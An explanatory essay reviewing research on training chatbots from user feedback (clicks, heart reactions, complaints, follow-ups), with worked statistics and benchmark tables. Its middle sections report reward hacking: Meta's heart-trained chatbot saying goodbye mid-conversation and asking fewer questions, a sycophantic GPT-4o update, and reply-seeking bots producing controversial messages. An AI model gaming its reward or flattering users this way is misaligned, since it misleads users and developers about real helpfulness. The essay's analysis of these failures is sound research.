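Suppose the old policy writes a warm draft 10% of the time and a formal one 90% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse. Users like 80% of the warm drafts and 30% of the formal ones. A log of 1,000 drafts from the old policy would contain about 100 warm drafts, 80 of them liked, and 900 formal drafts, 270 of them liked. The plain average is 35%. Importance weighting counts each warm draft 0.9/0.1 = 9 times and each formal draft 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 times, which gives (80 × 9 + 270 × 0.11)/1,000, or about 75%, the correct figure for the new policy.

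Weighting the drafts this way makes the estimate noisier, because it now rests almost entirely on 100 drafts. One extra liked draft among them moves the estimate by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 in the plain average. The variance grows roughly in line with the average squared weight, which is 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 0.11² ≈ 8.1. The 1,000 logged drafts therefore give about as precise an estimate as 123 drafts from the new policy would.

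The problem is much worse for whole answers, because a language model writes one word at a time and the weight for an answer is the product of the ratios for all its words. If the old policy is evenly split between two options at each word, and the new policy favours one of them 60–40, the ratio is 1.2 or 0.8 and its average square is 1.04. If the choices are independent, the average squared weight is 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50 for an answer of 100 words, and 1.04³⁰⁰ ≈ 129,000 for one of 300 words. Almost all the logged answers then have weights close to zero, and a handful determine the result. On-policy data is therefore very valuable, and an old log becomes less useful as the model changes.

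Importance weighting cannot help with a kind of answer that the old policy never wrote. Kreutzer and colleagues note that language systems in production often show only the most likely output, to avoid giving users worse ones. This leaves no alternative answers to weight, although a model can still learn something from the way similar words appear in answers to different prompts.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a model can also raise the estimate during training by making every logged answer with a reward above 0 more likely, including the poor ones. Subtracting the average reward from each reward reduces this problem. Another remedy is to train a reward model that can score answers missing from the log, and to use the logged reactions to correct its errors. Kreutzer and colleagues cite translation experiments in which this combination worked best.

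These methods correct for the difference between the old and new policies, but not for the fact that most users don't react. To correct for that in the same way, a developer would have to know how likely each user was to react. That likelihood probably depends on how satisfied the user was, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

### Does training on logged feedback help?

In their 2024 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human annotator, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred the trained models to the originals in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of comparisons. Most of the improvement came from exposure to conversations of any kind, much as most of the gain at eBay came from exposure to product titles. The original models had only learned to continue text, so almost any chat data would have improved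 them. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen conversations instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers and 79% for one also trained on complaints as negative examples.

Liu and colleagues tried the same approach, making praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. It helped Mistral-7B, which had not been trained for chat, but not Vicuna-7B, which had. Vicuna's score stayed about the same on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions written by people. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which log supplied the feedback.

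To test whether a complaint's content is useful, they then compared rewrites based on complaints with fresh answers to the same requests. GPT-4o-mini wrote both, and a reward model chose between them.

In LMSYS, the rewrite based on the complaint beat a fresh answer 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. In WildChat the figures were 44% and 9%. The gap shows that the rewrites did respond to the complaints, but they did no better than fresh answers even when the reward model was given the complaint.

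Finally, Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna and Mistral on 20,000 of each kind of answer. GPT-4 scored the results, and each figure is an average over five training runs:

| Model and source of complaints | MTBench, fresh answers | MTBench, rewrites | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
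| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The rewrites helped in three of the four cases on MTBench but were worse in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Complaints were also an unreliable guide to which requests to train on. Fresh answers to randomly chosen requests did better in every case on WildBench, though some of the differences were within the noise. On MTBench, they did better for Mistral and worse for Vicuna.

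### Is the signal weak, or the method?

Several features of this experiment would hide any value the complaints had. The most important is that a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the new answers. The complaints in LMSYS were mostly about Vicuna-13B, and GPT-4o-mini would have avoided many of the same faults without being told about them. Training on its answers to random LMSYS requests raised Mistral's WildBench score from −19 to 49, a far larger change than any effect of the complaints. Liu and colleagues chose this design because they had no public logs from newer models and because older models were bad at using feedback. A company that trains on complaints about its own best model has no stronger model to copy, so it might gain more from the complaints.

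The comparison also changed two things at once. GPT-4o-mini's prompt for the rewrite included both the complaint and the weak answer that provoked it, so the rewrite may have kept some of that answer's faults. In a fairer control, the model would revise the same weak answer without the complaint.

The models were then trained to give the rewrite as a reply to the original request, without the complaint. This teaches a model to guess wishes that the user hadn't expressed. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could explain the results, since guessing might help with MTBench's short questions but hurt on WildBench, where the model should follow detailed instructions. The noisy classifier may also have hurt the results. In the test with three labels, only 30% of the messages it labeled as complaints were complaints, so many rewrites may have responded to feedback that didn't exist.

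Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the fairer control in 2026 and attribute the problem to the judge. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model insert four kinds of error into good answers, such as swapping cause and effect or removing a crucial detail. Other models then revised the faulty answers, with or without a simulated complaint that explained what to fix. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. A small model (Qwen3-8B) fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. Vaguer complaints helped less, but telling the small model only that something was wrong still raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points.

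They repeated the comparison on 1,000 real complaints, after filtering out the personal ones. The large model resolved 89% of the problems when given the complaint and 70% without it, while the small model resolved 53% and 26%. Yet an AI judge that wasn't shown the complaints preferred the revisions made without them. When only the revision based on the complaint had resolved the problem, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Revisions made without the complaint had more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favored.

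These results make it much less likely that complaints are useless, and they cast doubt on the low win rates that Liu and colleagues found when the reward model couldn't see the complaint. They don't explain the win rates of 48% and 44% when it could see the complaint. They also don't show that training on complaints works, because nobody trained a model in this experiment, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training.

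The evidence on real complaints is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. An AI judge decided whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, so the model that had read the complaint had an obvious advantage. The judge agreed well with human annotators on the artificial errors (a kappa of 0.81) but only slightly on real complaints (0.24). The annotators also couldn't rule out that the revisions had introduced new faults, in which case some of the judge's preferences may have been reasonable.

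We can learn little from the experiment about tasks without checkable answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried to insert errors into 250 pieces of creative writing, but when annotators checked a sample, 40.6% of the altered texts were still acceptable answers, so the researchers left creative writing out of their main results. It is easier for an annotator to confirm that an altered command deletes the wrong accounts than to decide whether swapping two images has made a poem wrong.

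## What happens when quick ratings become the reward?

Complaints contain more information than clicks, but clicks are easier to turn into a reward. Meta trained its chatbot on users' heart reactions and released the new versions to the public, so its experiment covers everything from the original clicks to the resulting behaviour. Han and colleagues also report what went wrong.

### Why Meta chose hearts

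The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they looked at whether people who reacted to messages on their first day with Meta AI were still using it in their second week. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event, and controlled for factors such as how many prompts people sent on the first day. When a user's rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

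These effects are small. If 30% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds of staying would raise that to 31.6%. Ten percentage points is also a huge difference for a reaction that only one message in a thousand receives. And the regression can't show that lovable answers bring people back, because people who already like the product are probably more inclined both to give hearts and to return.

### Predicting hearts

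Next, Meta trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a message would get a heart, given up to ten turns of preceding conversation. The model started from Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's smaller language models, and trained on one million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. Hearts were a hundred times as common in this dataset as in normal use, which gave the model enough positive examples to learn from. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, although most of those users had probably just not bothered to react.

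The researchers tested the model on 5,000 later conversations. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). But it was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the training data barely helped.

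The reward model was much better at predicting how the public would react to a new version of the chatbot. Ten versions answered the same 10,000 prompts, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in live tests in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to stop releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. However, Meta had not directly trained any of those ten versions to attract hearts, and a score that predicts ordinary differences between models very well can become less reliable when models are trained to raise it.

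### The live test

Meta then trained three versions of the larger Llama 3 70B. In all three, the reward for helpfulness, which was based on annotators' choices between answers, had a weight of 0.7, and the reward for safety had a weight of 0.3. The weight of the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest reward, with the usual penalty for drift. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

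| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 4% and 16% drops in helpfulness that Han and colleagues report mean little as percentages, because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. Converting the score differences into predicted preferences is more informative. A drop of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the new version's answer to the original's about 44% of the time. For the milder version, the figure is about 48%. This conversion of averages is rough, but it suggests a noticeable loss of quality rather than a collapse.

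The headline result is also based on few hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts bring in 1,000 hearts, so the two gains amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts. Meta randomised users, but its significance test treats every prompt as independent. The smaller gain has a p-value of 0.034, and it would lose significance at the usual 5% level if the similarity among each user's reactions raised the variance by 17%. If each user sent 20 prompts, a correlation of just 0.01 between any two reactions from the same user would raise the variance by 19%. The larger gain would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as high.

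### "Bye! Sending love!"

The version with the strongest heart reward showed clear reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Users often send a heart to end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. As a result, the chatbot learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the chatbot said goodbye and promised to be there if the user needed anything. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

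The goodbyes account for little of the gain. If they kept getting twice as many hearts as other messages, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the 28% gain must come from something else, and Han and colleagues point to the more cheerful tone.

Meta's way of counting hearts could also have contributed, because it measures hearts per prompt. Suppose 1,000 conversations of ten prompts each receive ten hearts in total, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot asks fewer questions and the conversations shrink to eight prompts, the same ten hearts give a rate of 0.125%, a 25% rise even though users are no happier. The metrics Meta published for the three versions don't include conversation length or the share of users who came back, so it is hard to know how much this matters. The missing retention figure is awkward, since retention was one of the main reasons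 for choosing hearts. Han and colleagues suspect that the hacking wins short-term approval but reduces long-term use.

### More lovable or more capable?

Meta's result doesn't meet the tests for a capability gain. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses where people already gave the most hearts, so there is no sign of improvement on tasks outside the training data. The helpfulness model, which was the closest thing to an independent check, scored both versions below the original.

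Length can't explain the extra hearts, because answers changed in length by no more than 2% on average, but tone probably can. Han and colleagues say the signal mainly affects the model's personality, and they considered the reward model useful only for tone or style. They didn't compare training on hearts with a cheaper way to get a warmer chatbot, such as an instruction to be more cheerful or some examples written by paid annotators.

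A warmer tone can still be an improvement. Someone who wants to talk through a break-up may be better off with a kinder chatbot, and the woman who found her draft "too cold" might have liked the first version more if it had been warmer. But she got a better draft only by saying what was wrong with the old one, and users are less likely to do that when a chatbot asks fewer questions and ends the conversation early.

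### How over-optimisation works

The fall in helpfulness at Meta resembles over-optimisation, which is training on a stand-in for quality after real quality has stopped rising. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as examples long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare word fragments that a model repeats because they happen to raise the score.

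Three versions of a chatbot are too few to show how the damage grows with more training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked the damage as optimisation increased. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

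Their simplest way to optimise was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger n puts more pressure on the reward model. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the original policy with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in the gold score was close to:

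R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. Quality then peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where R = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. A developer would reach this point by picking the best of about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.16 and R falls to 0.66, so about a third of the improvement is lost. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

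Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then gave accurate predictions for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one Meta used, had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve quality for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

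Part of the problem is random error in the ratings. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but it is probably also overrated. If the errors and true quality are normally distributed with the same variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. This error makes progress slower than it looks but can't make quality fall.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because training produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping. A reward model can also treat a correlation as a cause. Meta's users gave hearts to warm goodbyes at the end of conversations that had gone well, but an early goodbye does not make a conversation go well.

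In the simulation, the gold labels were correct by definition, so the only possible error was in the small model's imitation of them. In Meta's experiment, the reward model could mispredict hearts, and hearts could also fail to reflect quality. The model predicted hearts fairly well, since the average predicted score rose by 18% and 33% in the two versions while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. But helpfulness went down as hearts went up, which even a perfect predictor of hearts would not have prevented. Gao and colleagues describe the gap between labels and what people really want as the main limitation of their work.

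### What has changed since 2022

Later experiments found the same pattern in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing this pattern in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

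Developers can try to reduce over-optimisation by collecting new feedback on the new model once it is deployed and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the training into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with small models and a simulated judge. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping the feedback from every round gave the best results. Policies that started each round from the previous round's model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

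Meta's chatbot might have stopped saying goodbye in the middle of conversations if Meta had retrained the reward model on new heart reactions. If users didn't give hearts to those goodbyes, the new reward model could learn to distinguish them from goodbyes at the end of a conversation. But new data can't correct a habit that users keep rewarding, such as giving cheerful but less helpful answers.

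More recent work also puts a limit on the value of volume. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show in a simplified model that the improvement in true quality can be no greater than:

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is how much true quality varies between answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Because of the minimum, extra optimisation stops helping once K exceeds the data term, so a developer should train further only with enough feedback to support it.

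Researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a simulated judge to test how the amount of data affects the results. The best achievable improvement grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the improvement were exactly proportional to that, a thousand times more data than their largest set would raise it by only about a quarter. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well and predicts larger gains. Both curves flatten quickly, which makes it less likely that the volume of user feedback will make up for its low quality, though nobody has yet tested the law on human preferences.

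Random mistakes were less of a problem in these experiments. The growth pattern persisted when noise reversed about a third of the labels. Mistakes that users share are harder to remove. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes another proposed remedy, which combines the scores of several reward models so that one model's errors have less effect. Shared mistakes limit this remedy too, because every model trained on Meta's hearts would have learned to score goodbyes highly.

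### Signals that keep people talking

Two experiments from 2023 rewarded chatbots for continuing conversations, and the effects were very different from those of hearts. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages from Meta's earlier chatbot, BlenderBot. They trained classifiers to predict how users would respond. For each new message, the chatbot wrote 20 candidates and a classifier picked one. Crowdworkers then compared the chosen messages with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for bad behaviour:

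| What the classifier predicted | Crowdworkers preferred new / original | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| User replies at all | 32% / 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User replies with 20 words or more | 43% / 31% | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| User replies joyfully, with 5 words or more | 36.5% / 27% | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

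Crowdworkers saw no improvement from selecting for any reply, and this produced the highest share of controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that these messages may have provoked users into answering. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages, though they point out that this could also keep a chatbot away from serious subjects. With 200 messages per row, some of the differences are uncertain. For example, the rise in controversial messages from 17% to 24.5% is from 34 messages to 49.

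All three signals increased the number of messages that sought information, whereas rewarding hearts at Meta halved the number of follow-up questions. Questions invite replies, so rewarding replies encourages them, but rewarding hearts discourages them because a heart often closes a conversation. Both changes reflect the choice of signal more than whether the user needed a question.

The experiment has stronger evidence of quality than Meta's, because crowdworkers who had no part in the original conversations preferred the messages chosen to draw long or joyful replies. Some of that preference may come from choosing among 20 candidates, whatever the signal. When Pang and colleagues used a control that picked the most probable candidate, crowdworkers preferred the messages chosen for long replies by 37% to 29.5%. They preferred those chosen for joyful replies by only 33% to 29%, a difference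 that could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues also never released the new chatbots, so they couldn't see how users would respond.

Chai, a company whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors or fictional characters, tested different versions of its chatbots on the public. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on several signals and used them to pick the best of four replies from the language model GPT-J. In a 30-day test, a reward for continuing the conversation made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. A reward for replies that users didn't ask the chatbot to rewrite lengthened conversations less, by 3.6%, but raised retention more, by 24.7%. Combining the two raised retention by 30.3%.

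Star ratings worked less well. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars made conversations 9.8% longer, while one that predicted four stars had no clear effect. When nearly all ratings are the maximum, the rare low ones are much more informative about quality.

The retention test used groups of at least 10,000 new users, which makes it more informative than Meta's count of hearts on a single message. However, Irvine and colleagues had no separate measure of quality, because they regarded engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot. Engagement also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. For example, adding one second of delay made conversations 3% shorter. The paper is also unfinished, with some results still given as "X%". It provides decent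 evidence that developers can train a chatbot for retention, but the experiment can't show whether users returned from habit or loneliness, or because the chatbot was good company.

### A minimum helpfulness score

Ways to control these effects would be useful beyond Meta. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users, and the coding company Cursor has found reward hacking in its live training. As a precaution, Meta tried several weights and preferred the mild one, 0.1. The researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes at that weight, but its gain in hearts was also less certain.

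Han and colleagues propose a stricter rule for future work, which would apply the heart reward only to answers that score high enough on helpfulness. In their experiment, each reward had its own set of prompts, so an answer could apparently earn a heart reward without passing any test of helpfulness. Suppose a user types "ok" halfway through planning a holiday, and the model writes four drafts. One is an affectionate goodbye, which is the most likely to get a heart. Under the proposed rule, the training system would discard the goodbye as unhelpful and use the heart reward only to choose among the other three. The same goodbye could pass the helpfulness test if the user had just said goodnight.

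A related method sets a limit on how far to train. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version in which researchers first train a model without restraint and note the reward score at which true quality peaks. They then train a new model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original. Finding the peak requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and a company that uses hearts would probably have to pay annotators for it.

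The minimum score has a similar drawback. Meta turned to hearts because annotators' judgments may not reflect what ordinary users want, but the helpfulness model was trained on those judgments. A high minimum would block any answer that users love and annotators undervalue, while a low one would let more of the hacking through. Training would also favour answers that the helpfulness model wrongly scores above the minimum. Han and colleagues did not test the rule, so it is unclear how many of the extra hearts would remain.

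## Can users' written replies teach a model what it got wrong?

A model trained on clicks has to learn by trial and error what users liked or disliked. Suppose that ending a family message with "Kind regards" lowers the share of users who like the draft from 60% to 50%. A developer would need about 380 rated drafts with the phrase and 380 without it to detect the difference reliably, according to the formula for A/B tests. A user can identify the problem in one message by typing "He's family, so drop the 'kind regards'."

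A click also applies equally to every word. When a thumbs-down serves as the reward, the update makes the whole draft less likely, including the sentences that were fine. These errors average out over many drafts, but slowly. A written correction can show which words to change and what to replace them with. But reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so it can't use a written complaint directly. Researchers have tried having the model rewrite its answer, having it score the old answer again with the complaint in view, and condensing the complaint into a short hint.

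### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had a model revise its answer whenever a WildChat user retried a request with some feedback. They then paired the revision with the original, treating the revision as the preferred answer. If the woman with the brother writes "Too cold", the warmer draft becomes y⁺ and the cold one y⁻. They instructed the model not to make the revision much longer unless the user asked for that, and to follow safety rules whatever the user suggested.

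A language model also summarised each user's past messages in up to five points about how that person likes to be answered. Jin and colleagues call this summary a persona. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without using a reward model in the update itself. The loss is:

L = −E[log σ(β(log[π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p)] − log[π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p)]))]

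Here x is the conversation so far, p is the persona, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and E is the average over all pairs. σ is the S-shaped function from reward modelling, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to a difference. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which a loss needs if training is to minimise it.)

Each log-ratio measures how much more likely training has made an answer. Both are zero at the start, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the warm draft by 3 and lowers that of the cold one by 2, then with β = 0.1, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. The complaint is not in the formula, so it affects training only through what the model wrote after reading it.

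Many requests have no follow-up. For each of these, Jin and colleagues had the model generate 64 answers and scored them with a reward model that was given the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair.

The personas also cast doubt on whether hearts show what people want. Rewarding hearts made Meta's chatbot bubblier, but among 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% seemed to prefer serious, formal answers and 4.9% casual, friendly and humorous ones. A language model inferred these preferences, and Meta's users were using a different product, but the gap between the two percentages is very wide.

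### How much did the users contribute?

The best-known result is a win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 20.9% before training. Jin and colleagues also trained two controls on the same kind of requests. One used answers that the model wrote afresh, without seeing the complaint or its earlier attempt, and the other used rewards from a reward model that had not read the persona:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Simulated user's verdict |
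|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| Fresh answers | 34.7 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites based on complaints | 35.2 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Rewards without personas | 77.0 | 64.4 | 47.9 |
| Rewards with personas | 77.9 | 64.3 | 51.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo judged the first two tests, which measure how well a model follows instructions that aren't tied to a particular user. For the last column, OpenAI's o3 read the persona of one of 100 WildChat users and chose between the model's answer and the one ChatGPT originally gave.

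Subtracting the control results gives a rough estimate of what the users' reactions added. Personas account for 0.9 points of a 57-point gain on AlpacaEval and none of the gain on Arena-Hard. Complaints account for 0.5 of 14.3 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 of 29.9 on Arena-Hard. The reactions made up a larger share of the gain when a simulated user judged the responses, with complaints adding 5.7 of 19.5 points and personas 3.4 of 18.8. So most of the improvement came from ordinary preference training on realistic requests, and the reactions helped mainly with tailoring responses to the individual user. The estimate of that benefit may be too high, because the judge's persona came from the same prompt that Jin and colleagues used to write personas for training.

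Length explains some of the rest. The model trained with personas scored 83.4% on AlpacaEval and the one trained without them 73.3%, but correcting for length shrinks that ten-point lead to less than one point. About half of the 5,000 users seemed to want expansive answers and only 36% concise ones, which may be why the personas made answers longer.

Ten people judged 50 turns each and preferred the two trained models to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. This confirms that the models improved. But the participants didn't compare the trained models with the controls, so the results don't show whether the users' reactions caused the improvement.

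Even in the method based on rewrites, much of the gain depended on the reward model. It was used to discard any rewrite that scored below the original, and further rules on length and score removed pairs that probably came from poor requests. On both the test with simulated users and the standard benchmarks, the gains were about three points without this filtering and roughly 20 with it. The reward model, Athene-RM-8B, was trained on conventional preference data, so the method still relies heavily on judgments from outside the conversations.

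The complaints probably looked less useful than they are because Jin and colleagues replaced the answers that users were complaining about. To avoid training on text by OpenAI's models, they deleted ChatGPT's answers from the logs and had Llama write new ones. The user who objected "i said 2000 + word", for example, was complaining about ChatGPT's essay, but the model revised Llama's. Some of the rewrites must therefore have tried to correct faults that the new answers didn't have.

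Variety among users helped. Training on conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than training on the same amount of data from ten people.

### Reasoning from simulated complaints

Jin and colleagues also report that learning from replies raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The training problems were all mathematical, but the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 26.3% to 33.1%, so the model seems to have become more capable at new tasks. The benchmarks have known answers, so no AI judge was involved.

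However, the researchers generated the complaints instead of collecting them from users. They took 10,000 faulty solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and produced comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Students who need help with a hard proof are less likely to be able to find its first wrong step. The results also lack a control in which the model revises or rewrites its solution without the comment, so it is unclear how much the comments contributed. The experiment shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but it provides little evidence about whether users would give such feedback.

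### Rereading the answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites and reward models. Their method scores the old answer twice. The first time, the model computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) given only the conversation that preceded the answer. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The training signal for token yᵢ is the change in its log-probability:

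Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Here x is the conversation, o is the user's next message and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before token i.

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose that before seeing the complaint, the model gave a 0.30 probability to a comma after "YES" and 0.70 to stopping. When it is shown the complaint, the comma falls to 0.03 and stopping rises to 0.97. The signal for the comma is log(0.03/0.30) ≈ −2.3, while the signal for "YES" is only +0.05 if its probability goes from 0.60 to 0.63. Training then discourages the extra words and barely changes the answer, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against "YES" as much as against the comma.

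The formula follows from a simple aim, which is that the model should behave without the complaint as it does with it. At each position, the KL divergence measures how far apart the two versions are:

KL = Σᵥ π(v) × [log π(v) − log π̄(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. π is the model without the message, and π̄ is the model with the message, which stays fixed during the update. In the example, the divergence is 0.30 × 2.3 − 0.70 × 0.33 ≈ 0.46. Differentiating with respect to the model's parameters, and using the rule ∇π(v) = π(v)∇log π(v), gives:

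∇KL = −Σᵥ π(v) × ∇log π(v) × A(v) + Σᵥ π(v) × ∇log π(v)

The last sum is zero because it is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The remaining term is the standard reinforcement learning update, with A(v) in place of the reward. Because the model sampled its tokens from π, the update can use the token it wrote instead of summing over all possible tokens and still be correct on average.

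Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that adding the user's message to the prompt works like Bayes' rule, raising the probability of answers that would have made the message more likely. This assumption fits complaints poorly. "I said YES or NO only" is far more likely after "YES, water is wet." than after "YES", so applying Bayes' rule strictly would favour the faulty answer. The method probably works because the model treats the message as an instruction, and a model that follows instructions poorly would get a poor signal.

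### Results on four small models

The training data came from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat in which users had shown dissatisfaction or asked for changes. It supplied 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 follow-ups. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested two models from the Qwen3 family and two from Olmo 3, before and after training:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
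|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

AI judges scored AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, and MMLU-Pro is multiple choice. No model gained more than 1.3 points on either IFEval or MMLU-Pro, and the paper gives no error bars for any of these figures. Qwen3-4B had by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval, but it lost more than a tenth of its score on the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably.

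The most encouraging result is in creative writing, a task without checkable answers, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 13.7 to 16.2. The gain depended on the choice of conversations. When the researchers trained the same model on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, its creative writing score reached only 14.0 and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Its gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval were about half as large as with the chosen conversations.

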